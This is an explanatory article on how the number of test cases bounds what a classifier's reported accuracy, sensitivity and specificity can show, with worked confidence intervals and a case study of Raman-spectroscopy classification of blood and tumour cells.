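# How the number of test cases limits what a classifier's reported accuracy can show

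## What each performance ratio counts, and how chance enters it

A classifier is a program or rule that assigns each item it receives to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts emails into two classes; a diagnostic program might sort tissue samples into a dozen. Developers test a classifier on items whose true class they know and which they kept out of the training data, and count how often it is right. These items are called test cases. All the usual measures of performance are fractions of such counts, and each fraction has its own denominator, n, the number of test cases it covers. The true accuracy of a classifier is the share it would get right over an unlimited supply of cases of the same kind. When n is small, the reported accuracy can differ widely from the true accuracy by chance. A reported accuracy of 95% on 60 people is compatible with a true accuracy of 87% or 98%.

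Regulators are stricter about reporting uncertainty than many researchers are. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies that submit AI-enabled medical devices to report confidence intervals, roughly the range of plausible values for the true figure, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026). More than half of the papers at the 2023 MICCAI conference on medical imaging gave no measure of uncertainty, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). Among the classification papers that did give one, only 12% gave a confidence interval.

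### The confusion matrix

An invented test uses 200 tissue samples: 20 of a rare tumour, 60 of a common tumour and 120 of healthy tissue. The confusion matrix is the table that counts these samples by their true class and the class the classifier assigned.

| True class | Assigned to rare tumour | Assigned to common tumour | Assigned to healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tumour | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
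| Common tumour | 4 | 51 | 5 | 60 |
| Healthy | 2 | 6 | 112 | 120 |
| Total | 22 | 60 | 118 | 200 |

Correct assignments lie on the diagonal. With two classes, one is usually called "positive" (the disease, the fraud) and the other "negative". For more than two, the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) follows the standard method of treating each class in turn as positive and all the others together as negative. The ratios below treat the rare tumour as positive.

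Sensitivity is the share of cases truly in a class that the classifier assigns to it. Its denominator is the total of the table's top row, 16 + 3 + 1 = 20, so the sensitivity for the rare tumour is 16/20, or 80.0%. Specificity is the share of cases truly outside the class that the classifier does not assign to it. Its denominator is the total of the other two rows, 60 + 120 = 180. The classifier wrongly labelled 4 + 2 = 6 of these cases as the rare tumour, so the specificity is 174/180, or 96.7%.

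The predictive values group cases by the classifier's output. Positive predictive value is the share of cases assigned to a class that truly belong to it. Its denominator is the first column, 16 + 4 + 2 = 22, so its value is 16/22, or 72.7%. Negative predictive value is the share of cases not assigned to the class that truly lie outside it. Its denominator is the other two columns, 60 + 118 = 178, of which 3 + 1 = 4 were rare tumours, so its value is 174/178, or 97.8%. In information retrieval, sensitivity is called "recall" and positive predictive value is called "precision" (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024, *Selecting a classification performance measure*).

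Overall accuracy is the share of all samples classified correctly, here (16 + 51 + 112)/200, or 89.5%. Class-averaged accuracy, also known as macro accuracy, is the mean of the accuracies for each class. Here those are 80.0%, 85.0% and 93.3%, which gives 86.1%. The 20 rare tumours therefore count as much as the 120 healthy samples. The choice of measure matters most when a classifier defaults to the most common class. One that labelled every sample "healthy" would have an overall accuracy of 60% and a class-averaged accuracy of 33%.

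A test of 200 samples, 20 of them from the rare tumour, measures overall accuracy on 200 cases but sensitivity for that tumour on only 20. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) singles out this difference in denominators as what matters when planning a test. With many classes, the sensitivities have small and unequal denominators, while specificity usually has a large one because it counts cases from all the other classes. *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?* (Lovell, Capra and colleagues, 2022) likewise notes that a test set can be large overall but contain hardly any cases of the class of interest.

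The large denominator of specificity also has a drawback, because it pools easy distinctions with hard ones. Suppose the testers include ten times as many healthy samples, 1,200 instead of 120, and the classifier errs on them at the same rate. The specificity for the rare tumour rises from 96.7% to 98.1%, but the classifier still mistakes 4 in every 60 common tumours for rare ones, and that may be the distinction a doctor cares about. Beleites and colleagues therefore prefer to examine each off-diagonal cell separately.

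In a two-class problem, the specificity of one class is the sensitivity of the other, so its denominator is the size of the other class, which may be the smaller of the two. Merging the two tumour classes into one, "tumour", leaves 80 tumour samples, of which the classifier recognises 74, and 120 healthy samples, of which it recognises 112. The specificity for "tumour" is 112/120, or 93.3%. This is also the sensitivity for "healthy", because "not tumour" and "healthy" are now the same 120 samples.

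Testers choose the denominators of sensitivity and specificity when they collect the samples, but the denominator of a predictive value depends on the classifier's results. The positive predictive value here is based on the 22 samples the classifier assigned to the rare tumour; a more cautious classifier might have assigned only 12. Predictive values also depend on prevalence, the share of cases in a population that truly belong to the class. The rare tumour makes up a tenth of the invented test set. If it made up a hundredth of the samples in a real clinic, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the positive predictive value would drop from 73% to about 20%. In an example from Hand and colleagues, a classifier recognises 99% of fraudulent card transactions and 99% of legitimate ones, but only 1 transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, so 91% of the transactions it flags are legitimate.

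### The binomial model

How far can 16 out of 20 lie from the truth by luck alone? The usual model is a weighted coin. Each test case is a toss that comes up "correct" with probability p, the true value of the ratio, and the test consists of n independent tosses. The chance of exactly k correct answers is then

C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of n. This is the binomial distribution. A classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% gets 16 of 20 right in only about 22% of such tests. In about 7% of them it gets 19 or 20 right and looks superb, and in about 9% it gets 13 or fewer right and looks mediocre.

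The typical size of these deviations follows in a few steps. Score each case 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is p. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from p, is p · (1 − p)² + (1 − p) · p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number correct, k, has variance np(1 − p). Dividing a count by n divides its variance by n². The observed ratio p̂ = k/n therefore has

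variance = p(1 − p)/n,  standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between an observed ratio and its true value, p. Because p is unknown, we use the observed ratio in its place to get a rough standard error for each ratio in the invented test.

| Ratio for the rare tumour | Count | Value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 16 of 20 | 80.0% | 8.9 points |
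| Positive predictive value | 16 of 22 | 72.7% | 9.5 points |
| Negative predictive value | 174 of 178 | 97.8% | 1.1 points |
| Specificity | 174 of 180 | 96.7% | 1.3 points |
| Overall accuracy | 179 of 200 | 89.5% | 2.2 points |

All five ratios come from one test, but their precision differs by a factor of about eight. Part of the difference comes from p. The product p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. High ratios therefore have small standard errors in absolute terms, but for a very good classifier the interesting quantity is the error rate. At a true accuracy of 99% and n = 100, the standard error is 1 percentage point, as large as the error rate.

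The rest of the difference comes from n. The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so n must be four times as large to halve it and a hundred times as large to cut it to a tenth. Reducing the standard error of the rare tumour's sensitivity from 8.9 points to 4.5 takes 80 rare tumours. If one sample in ten is a rare tumour, as in the invented test, that means collecting about 800 samples.

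### What the model assumes, and what it leaves out

The coin model assumes that the cases are independent, so ten images of one patient do not count as ten cases. The cases can differ in difficulty, because if the testers draw them at random from the population, every draw has the same chance of being a case the classifier gets right.

The binomial formula also requires the classifier to stay fixed. Hand and colleagues distinguish the performance of one classifier, with parameters learned from one training set, from the performance of a training method across all the training sets it might have received. The formula applies only to the first. André and colleagues also study a fixed classifier, since a hospital would use one trained model rather than a training method.

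Cross-validation is a common way to test a classifier when data are scarce. Developers split the data into, for example, five parts, train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and rotate until every case has been a test case once. Often they repeat this with new splits and report how much the result varied. Beleites and colleagues warn that this variation can understate the uncertainty. If the models are so stable that they give each case the same answer whichever split they come from, the repetitions agree perfectly and the reported variation is zero. But the number of distinct cases has not grown, so the result is as affected by chance as any other test of that size.

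Finally, the test cases must be a representative sample of the cases the classifier will meet in use. When they are not, the result has a bias, an error in the same direction each time someone repeats the test. Bias can arise because the test cases are cleaner than real ones, because some of them leaked into the training data, or because the developers tried twenty versions of the classifier on the same test set and reported the best. Beleites and colleagues treat testing as a measurement like any other, with a random error and a systematic one. Only the random error shrinks as n grows, so a biased test with a million cases gives a very precise but wrong result.

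### Four intervals for 57 out of 60

A standard error is more useful when converted into a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method meant to capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The 95% describes the method, since any single interval either contains the true value or does not. A method's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which its interval actually contains the true value, and it can be lower than the stated 95%.

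*Beyond Anatomy* (Madani, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a classifier that uses brain scans to tell people with autism from people without it. The classifier averages the outputs of five neural networks, which treat the brain as a graph of connected regions. Of the 400 people in the data, 280 were in the training set, 60 in the tuning set and 60 in the final test set. The classifier scored 95.0% on the final test, which matches 57 correct out of 60.

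**Wald.** The textbook interval takes the observed ratio and goes 1.96 standard errors either way, because a quantity that follows the normal (bell-shaped) curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time:

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 57 of 60, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/60) = 0.028, and the interval runs from 89.5% to 100.5%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The result is even odder when there are no errors, because the interval shrinks to a single point. Still, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) remark in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that this interval has won almost universal acceptance in practice.

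The Wald formula goes wrong because it computes the standard error at the observed accuracy of 95%, although observed accuracies vary around the true value. Suppose the true accuracy is 87%. With 60 people, the standard error at that value is 4.3 points, so an observed 95% is 1.8 standard errors away, which is not especially surprising. The Wald standard error is only 2.8 points, which makes the same gap 2.8 standard errors, so 87% falls outside the Wald interval.

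**Wilson.** The remedy goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, a note of four pages. The Wilson interval consists of all true values p that a test with the normal curve would not reject, where each candidate p brings its own standard error:

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² · p(1 − p)/n,  with z = 1.96

This is a quadratic inequality in p. Solving it gives the two ends of the interval:

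(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) · √(n · p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

Since z² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is roughly the ratio obtained by adding two successes and two failures to the observed counts. For the autism classifier, that moves the centre from 95.0% to 92.3%. The interval runs from 86.3% to 98.3%, the same figures that Madani and colleagues calculate. It extends 8.7 percentage points below the observed 95.0% but only 3.3 above, and it cannot pass 100%.

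**Clopper–Pearson.** Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, calculated limits directly from the binomial distribution. If a classifier gets k answers right, the lower limit is the true accuracy at which k or more correct answers would occur in just 2.5% of tests, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which k or fewer would occur in just 2.5%. For 57 correct answers out of 60, the limits are 86.1% and 99.0%, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 86.1% would get 57 or more right in one test out of forty. Clopper and Pearson also published charts for reading off the limits or planning sample size.

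No simple formula gives these limits, but software easily computes them from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the lower limit as the 2.5% point of the Beta(k, n − k + 1) curve and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of Beta(k + 1, n − k). Many authors call the interval "exact" because its coverage never drops below the stated level. This guarantee makes the interval wider. By Thulin's approximation, its average width exceeds 2 × 1.96 standard errors by about 1/n, which is 1.7 percentage points for 60 people.

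A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution of beliefs about p before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the updated distribution after k correct answers out of n is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1). The range between its 2.5% and 97.5% points is a 95% credible interval. For the autism classifier, the updated distribution is Beta(58, 4) and the interval runs from 86.3% to 98.2%.

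| Interval | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 89.5% | 100.5% |
| Wilson | 86.3% | 98.3% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 86.1% | 99.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 86.3% | 98.2% |

A 95% credible interval holds the true value with 95% probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior. People often misread a 95% confidence interval as having this meaning, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Madani and colleagues put the usual accuracy on this kind of data, brain scans pooled from many hospitals and research centres, at 65–70%. A researcher who knew that would hardly accept a prior that treats accuracies of 5%, 50% and 95% as equally likely.

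In this example, the limits of the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals differ by less than one percentage point. The lower limits for accuracy are all near 86%, which corresponds to an error rate of about 14%, nearly three times the reported 5%.

The 65–70% accuracy usual for earlier classifiers lies well below even that lower end. If this classifier's true accuracy were 70%, the chance of it getting 57 or more of 60 cases right would be less than two in a million. Sampling luck therefore doesn't explain the gap, which leaves a difference in what the test measured. The 60 people came from scanning sites that also supplied training data, so the test did not show how the classifier would perform at a new site. Madani and colleagues add that feedback from the test set may have influenced which version of the classifier the developers kept. In a separate analysis of 1,035 people from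 the same data collection, with different processing and different models, the best classifier reached 69.4% and a graph-based one 58.3%. The interval from 86.3% to 98.3% holds, at best, for new people from the same sites, because none of the four formulas accounts for differences between sites or feedback from the test set.

### The step size of a small test

Counts are whole numbers, so a ratio can only change in steps. With 60 test cases, each step in accuracy is 100/60 = 1.67 percentage points. One more mistake would have lowered the autism classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 93.3%. An earlier, simpler network in the same work scored 73.3%, or 44 of 60, so the classifier that scored 95.0% got 13 more people right.

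The steps are larger when a ratio counts only one class. Madani and colleagues do not say how many of the 60 people in the test set had autism, but half of the 400 people did. If the test set was also split evenly, the sensitivity for autism is calculated from 30 people and moves in steps of 3.3 percentage points. A result of 28 out of 30 would have a Wilson interval from 78.7% to 98.2%.

Readers can also use step size to check published figures. Madani and colleagues list a third network, between those at 73.3% and 95.0%, with an accuracy of 84.0%. Fifty correct out of 60 is 83.3%, and 51 out of 60 is 85.0%. No whole number of people gives 84.0%, so the figure cannot be a plain count over those 60. Among all test sets of up to 80 cases, only those with 25, 50 or 75 can produce an accuracy that rounds to 84.0%. Madani and colleagues flag the problem and suspect that the figure is an average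 over several splits of the data. They leave it in their table but decline to draw conclusions from the gap between it and the 73.3%. An impossible percentage doesn't necessarily mean that anyone did anything wrong, but it does mean that the stated denominator is not the real one, and readers need the real one to work out an interval.

Sixty cases is close to the median of 62 that André and colleagues cite for the 2023 MICCAI papers on segmentation, the task of outlining organs or tumours in an image. The table below gives the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points, for a range of test sizes and observed ratios. Where no whole number of cases gives the exact ratio, as with 99% of 10, the entry is calculated by putting the ratio directly into the formula.

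| Test cases (n) | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.9 | Ratio 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.7 | 38.6 | 29.1 |
| 25 | 36.5 | 24.4 | 14.9 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| 400 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

From 100 cases to 400, the width falls by about half at ratios of 0.5 and 0.9, as the square root predicts, and by rather more at 0.99. Narrow intervals require many cases. For a true ratio of 95%, Thulin calculates that a Clopper–Pearson interval with an expected width of 5 points requires 329, more than five times as many as the autism test had. Here n is the denominator of the ratio in question, so the sensitivity for the rare tumour in the invented test belongs between the rows for 10 and 25, even though the test had 200 samples.

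## Five kinds of blood cell told apart by their light spectra

Tumour cells sometimes circulate in the blood of cancer patients, but they are so rare that they are hard to find. Raman spectroscopy is one way to recognise them. A laser shines on a single cell, and a tiny fraction of the light scatters back at a changed wavelength. The pattern of changes, called the Raman spectrum, depends on the cell's proteins, fats and other molecules. In *Towards detection and identification of circulating tumour cells using Raman spectroscopy*, Neugebauer, Bocklitz and colleagues (2010) trained a classifier on the spectra of 1,210 cells of five types. It distinguished tumour cells from healthy ones with a sensitivity above 99.7% and identified the exact cell type about 92% of the time.

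Three years later Beleites and colleagues, including several members of the earlier group, used about 2,550 spectra of the same five cell types to study how many test cases it takes to find out how good such a classifier is. Their data covered 372 red blood cells, 569 white blood cells, 558 and 532 cells from two breast cancer lines (MCF-7 and BT-20) and 518 cells from a leukaemia line (OCI-AML3).

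Some of the five cell types are much easier to identify than others. Haemoglobin gives red blood cells a signature that a person can spot by eye. White blood cells differ only subtly from tumour cells, and the three tumour lines have no distinctive features that separate them. The classifier compresses each spectrum into ten numbers and then draws straight boundaries between the classes, a method known as PLS-LDA. When trained on the full data, its sensitivity was 99% for red blood cells, 97% for white blood cells and 75% for BT-20, one of the tumour lines.

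The cells came from only five donors and five cultivation batches, so they were not really independent. Beleites and colleagues knew this but deliberately treated them as independent for most of the study, because this gave them a data set large enough to use as ground truth.

### Small data sets with a known answer

Studies in this field typically have between 5 and 25 independent cases per class. Beleites and colleagues imitated this by drawing 100 small data sets from the large one, each growing to 25 cells per class, and kept the remaining spectra as a large test set. Even that test set gave imprecise estimates for red blood cells, the smallest class, where the 95% interval could extend 5.2 percentage points either way.

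They therefore also generated artificial spectra, matching the real ones in the average spectrum of each class and in how the intensities at different wavelengths vary together. This gave them another 100 small data sets and a test set of 40,000 spectra per class. With 40,000 cases, the standard error of a sensitivity is at most a quarter of a percentage point.

As each small data set grew, they retrained the classifier and plotted its sensitivity against the number of training cases. Researchers use this plot, called a learning curve, to judge whether more training data would be worth collecting. At every size they tested the classifiers both by five-fold cross-validation, repeated 100 times with new splits, and on the large test set. A laboratory with only the small data set could do the cross-validation but not the second test. Both tests used the same trained models, so any difference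 between the two curves came from the test cases.

With 20 training cells per class, the classifiers recognised almost all red blood cells, about 90% of white blood cells and about two-thirds of BT-20 cells. Cross-validation on the small data sets often failed to show this. In the simulated example that Beleites and colleagues follow in detail, cross-validation greatly overestimated the sensitivity for red blood cells, and in other runs it underestimated that sensitivity by as much. The models in this example happened to be exceptionally good at white blood cells after 4 to 10 training cells, but the cross-validated curve had two dips in that range. For BT-20, the curve swung up and down with each added cell until the data set had nine per class. One real data set gave a curve for white blood cells close to the true one, but its curve for BT-20 had the wrong shape.

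The binomial standard error explains most of this. With 25 test cells and a true sensitivity of two-thirds, it is 9.4 percentage points. The classifier's sensitivity for BT-20 rises from about 67% with 20 training cells per class to 75% with the full data, and this 8-point gain is smaller than one standard error.

### What a hundred repetitions can add

Repeating cross-validation 100 times on 25 cells per class yields 2,500 predictions for each class, but all of them are about the same 25 cells. Agreement between repetitions can therefore be misleading, as the full data set shows. For BT-20, 90% of the repetitions gave a sensitivity between 74% and 76%. But if the 532 BT-20 cells were independent draws, chance variation in which cells the laboratory measured would by itself produce a 90% range from about 72% to 78%, three times as wide.

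O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove an exact formula for this. For a result averaged over R repetitions,

variance = sampling variance + (split noise)/R

The sampling variance comes from which cases happened to be in the data set, and the split noise comes from the random assignment of those cases to folds. Repetition reduces only the split noise, so R = 100 cuts it to a hundredth and leaves the sampling variance unchanged. The proof holds at every sample size, but it requires independent cases and a training method whose result does not depend on the order of its training data.

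How much repetition helps therefore depends on how large the split noise was to begin with, and this depends on the stability of the classifier. Suppose that a share s of all the models trained during the repetitions recognise a particular cell. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = variance of s between cells + average of s(1 − s)

Repetition averages away the second part. If the models always agree, s is 1 for some cells and 0 for the rest, so s(1 − s) is zero and there is nothing to average away. A classifier that recognises the same three-quarters of BT-20 cells every time has a standard error of 8.7 points on 25 cells, however often anyone repeats the test. Now suppose instead that every model recognises half the cells, and that the other half are a coin toss that depends on the training set. The average sensitivity is still 75%, but two-thirds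 of the variance now lies in the second part. Enough repetitions would bring the standard error down to 5 points, which a single test would need 75 cells to match. (The sum leaves out the effect of the cells on training, which adds variation of its own.)

In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) recommend splitting the data repeatedly, and they found the benefit larger than many researchers expect. Each of their splits held out 20% of the data for testing. They measured the benefit as how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to give an equally steady result. Testing every case exactly once would give a factor of about 5. After 200 random splits on simulated data, the factor was 4.8 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, 10 for a small neural network, and 15 for a regression on randomly generated features. On real images of tissue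 and real customer reviews, it was as high as about 11 after only 20 splits.

This fits the formula, since unstable methods have a lot of split noise to remove. Eve and colleagues also accept that some variance remains however many splits one makes, because the data set is finite. Their results do count against a simple rule in *Cross-validation failure* (2017), which treats the binomial spread for 30, 100 or 300 samples as a lower bound on the error of cross-validation. When the factor exceeds 5, the noise from testing is smaller than the binomial formula gives for the whole data set. But O'Connell and Speiser point out that each case also affects the result through the models it helps to train, which the formula omits because it assumes a fixed classifier.

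The gain also applies only to estimates of a training method's average performance, which can differ greatly from the performance of one trained model. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70% to 85% of single splits, but it occasionally failed badly, so BERT was slightly better on average.

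The blood cell models are probably at the stable end of the range. PLS-LDA is a linear method, and Beleites and colleagues limited it to ten numbers per spectrum partly to keep it stable. The models did vary when trained on only a few cells, but the simulation, which could separate the two sources of error, showed that most of the uncertainty in the cross-validated results came from the small number of test cells.

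### From 6 of 6 to 141 cells

Beleites and colleagues used Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior to work out how many test cells would be enough. They chose the shortest interval that contains 95% of the probability, which differs slightly from the interval left after cutting off 2.5% at each end.

In the paper's smallest example, one simulated run of cross-validation classified all six red blood cells correctly. After 6 correct answers out of 6, the probability that the true sensitivity lies below some value L is L⁷. The interval leaves out the lowest 5% of the probability, so L⁷ = 0.05 and L = 0.65. A perfect score on six cells is therefore compatible with a classifier that misses a third of red blood cells. In general, the lower limit after n correct answers out of n is the (n + 1)th root of 0.05, which reaches 95% at n = 58.

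Imperfect scores need more test cases to estimate precisely. If a classifier recognises 90 of 100 white blood cells, the interval runs from 83% to 94%. White blood cells are fairly easy to recognise, so Beleites and colleagues would consider 83% "quite bad" and 94% "quite good". They conclude that even 100 cells, four times as many as in their small data sets, would be too few for a practical judgement of this classifier.

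Narrowing the interval to a width of 10 percentage points takes 141 cells if the observed sensitivity is 90%, and 153 if it is 89%. The required number is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the sensitivity, and this product rises from 0.090 at 90% to 0.098 at 89%. This makes planning awkward, because the number of test cases needed depends on the sensitivity that the test is supposed to measure. Planning for a sensitivity of 50%, where the interval is widest, is safe but requires many more cells.

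The classifier needed about 20 training cells per class to reach 90% for white blood cells. Confirming that figure to within about 5 percentage points either way takes seven times as many test cells.

### Why specificity looks better than it is

In the same test, the classifier's specificity for BT-20 appears both higher and more precise than its sensitivity. Of the 2,017 cells in the full data that were not BT-20, it left about 97% out of the BT-20 class, with a standard error of 0.4 points if the cells were independent. Its sensitivity was 75%, with a standard error of 1.9 points, about five times as large.

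Specificity is high partly because of the number of classes. A program that ignored the spectra and assigned labels at random, in proportion to the class sizes, would label 15% of all cells as red blood cells. It would correctly identify only 15% of the red blood cells, but it would correctly exclude 85% of the other cells. Beleites and colleagues estimate that guessing gives a specificity of 77% to 85% for their five classes and a sensitivity of around 20%. A specificity of 80% therefore looks respectable even though guessing can achieve it, while a sensitivity of 20% is obviously poor.

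The precision comes from pooling. Here is how the 97% for BT-20 breaks down by true cell type:

| True cell type | Cells | Labelled BT-20 by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 372 | 0% |
| White blood cells | 569 | 0% |
| MCF-7 (breast cancer) | 558 | 4% |
| OCI-AML3 (leukaemia) | 518 | 7% |

Almost half of the denominator is healthy blood cells, which the classifier almost never mistook for BT-20. Another quarter is MCF-7, and confusing two breast cancer lines may not matter much to a doctor. Beleites and colleagues consider the distinction between breast cancer and leukaemia clinically important. The classifier mistook 7% of the 518 leukaemia cells for BT-20, more than twice the pooled error rate of 3% for all 2,017 cells. It also labelled 13% of BT-20 cells as leukaemia.

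### Showing that a new classifier is better

Researchers often want to compare two classifiers, and this usually takes more test cases than measuring one. Suppose that a laboratory improves its instrument. It tested the old classifier on n₁ cells and tests the new one on n₂ different cells. The variances of two independent results add up even when one subtracts the results, so

standard error of the difference = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

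In the main example of Beleites and colleagues, the old classifier has a true sensitivity of 75% for BT-20 and was tested on 25 cells. The new one has a true sensitivity of 90%. If the new classifier is tested on 100 cells, the standard error of the difference in measured sensitivity is 9.2 percentage points. Testing it on 1,000 cells reduces the error to 8.7 points, and adding more would barely reduce it further, because the old classifier's 25 cells contribute 8.7 points on their own.

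This limits the power of the comparison, which is its chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80%. Beleites and colleagues gave the new classifier 100,000 test cells, in effect an unlimited number, and found a power of only 62%.

The 62% can be checked by hand. With so many cells, the new classifier's sensitivity of 90% is almost certain, so the only question is whether the old one could be equally sensitive. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% gets 22.5 of 25 cells right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The laboratory can claim an improvement only if the old classifier's result is more than 1.96 standard deviations below that average, which means 19 or fewer cells right. If the old classifier's true sensitivity is 75%, this happens in 62% of tests. In the other 38%, it gets 20 or more right by chance, and no amount of work on the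 new classifier can change that score.

The 62% applies to planning, before the old classifier's result is known. After that, the next step depends on the old classifier's score. If it was 18 of 25, a large enough test of the new classifier will show the difference, but if it was 21, the laboratory has to test the old classifier again.

Spreading the effort equally works much better. With 100 cells for each classifier, the standard error of the difference is 5.3 points. A true difference of 15 points is then 2.8 standard errors, enough to detect it with the usual 80% power.

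A larger improvement takes fewer cells to show, but the number needed depends heavily on the classifier's true sensitivity and the risks the laboratory accepts. If the new classifier had a sensitivity of 97.5%, and the laboratory accepted a 10% risk of falsely claiming an improvement and a 10% risk of missing a real one, 63 new cells would be enough to show an improvement over the old result on 25 cells. If the true sensitivity were 96%, the laboratory would need 117 cells, although the difference between the two sensitivities is only about one mistake in 63 cells. With both risks at 5%, even the 97.5% classifier would need at least 300 cells.

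A laboratory can avoid much of this work if it can test both classifiers on the same cells, because then neither has an easier set. This is possible when the improvement is in the software that analyses the spectra, but not when the instrument is new and the laboratory has to grow new cultures because the old cells are gone.

Repeating cross-validation does not replace having more cases here either. In the experiments of Eve and colleagues, many splits ranked two algorithms correctly more reliably than a single split did. But a significance test within one cross-validation run detected the differences far less often, and adding splits did not change this at their sample sizes.

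### Five batches instead of 558 cells

All these numbers are calculated as if every cell were an independent case. Beleites and colleagues also ran the cross-validation with all cells from the same donor or cultivation batch kept together, either in training or in testing.

| Cell type | Cells | Sensitivity, split by cell | Sensitivity, split by donor or batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red blood cells | 372 | 99% | 97% |
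| White blood cells | 569 | 97% | 87% |
| MCF-7 | 558 | 91% | 31% |
| BT-20 | 532 | 75% | 38% |
| OCI-AML3 | 518 | 89% | 30% |

The classifier could no longer tell the three tumour lines apart, and assigned their cells to the three lines almost evenly. But it still labelled at most 2% of any tumour line as healthy, so the near-perfect separation of tumour and healthy cells that Neugebauer and colleagues reported may well carry over to new batches. Their 92% for exact cell types is more doubtful, since their 1,210 cells came from three donors and three batches. Beleites and colleagues note that PLS-LDA with ten numbers per spectrum is a very restrictive method, and that recognising circulating tumour cells requires more elaborate models.

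Specificity barely registers the collapse. For MCF-7 it falls from about 95% to about 83%, while sensitivity falls by 60 points.

The fall from 91% to 31% is due to bias. Luck in drawing the cells cannot explain it, because both figures come from the same 558 cells and only the training data differed. When cells from one batch are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can learn the peculiarities of that batch, such as the state of the culture or the laser on the day, and use them to recognise the test cells. More cells from the same five batches would not remove this error. The 91% measures how well the classifier handles new cells from batches it was trained on, which is not what a clinic would need to know.

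The other problem is the true number of test cases, which also affects the 31%. Beleites and colleagues suggest calculating the interval from the observed ratio and the number of batches or patients, instead of the number of spectra. The Wilson interval for 31% runs from 27% to 35% with n = 558 cells, and from 8% to 71% with n = 5 batches. The wider interval is the cautious extreme, because it would be right only if the cells in a batch were either all classified correctly or all misclassified. The true uncertainty lies somewhere between the two. Splitting by batch removes the bias but leaves a result far less certain than 558 cells would suggest.

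Later studies have found the same bias with other samples. Guo, Bocklitz and colleagues (2017), in *Common mistakes in cross-validating classification models*, used Raman spectra of three cell types with nine replicates each. They concluded that a reliable estimate requires splitting the data at the highest level of its structure. Splitting at a lower level did less harm when they used cross-validation only to choose a model's settings. *Shining a light on brain tumors*, a review of Raman spectroscopy in the operating room, cites an earlier review in which studies that split by spectrum reported consistently higher accuracies than studies that split by patient.

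Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Handheld Raman spectroscopy for ex vivo molecular assessment of cervical lesions*, report both kinds of result for tissue from 74 patients. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random cancer case higher than a random case without cancer. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.774 when they analysed the 212 spectra one by one, but 0.519 when they kept each patient's spectra together and tuned the models on training patients only.

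Zhang and colleagues give the second figure as 0.519 ± 0.051, but the 0.051 is the spread between repetitions of the cross-validation. Only 11 of the 74 patients had invasive cancer. With 11 patients in one group and 63 in the other, the AUC of a classifier that guesses has a standard error of 0.095, nearly twice 0.051. The result is compatible with both a useless classifier and a mediocre one with an AUC of about 0.7.

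Even a tiny study can look sound when its data are split correctly by patient. In *Label-Free Biochemical Characterization and Subtype Classification of Human Breast Pathologies*, Nguyen, Mai and Ngo (2026) classified 100 spectra of breast tissue, always testing on a patient who was absent from the training data. Their classifier got 89 spectra right, which would give an interval from 81% to 94% if the spectra were treated as independent. But the spectra came from only five patients, one for each type of tissue. The classifier got most of each patient's spectra right, so a majority vote would give 5 correct out of 5, with a Bayesian lower limit of 61%. The sensitivity of 90% comes from three patients and the specificity of 87.5% from two. Nguyen and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effect of a disease from the peculiarities of the one patient who had it.

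### How far 75 to 100 cases go

Beleites and colleagues say that testing a good but not perfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 cases. This number applies to each class separately because it is the denominator of that class's sensitivity. The table gives the width of the 95% Wilson interval, in percentage points, for three observed sensitivities.

| Test cases in the class | Sensitivity 75% | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 95% |
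|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.3 | 24.4 | 19.9 |
| 75 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| 141 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 7.5 |

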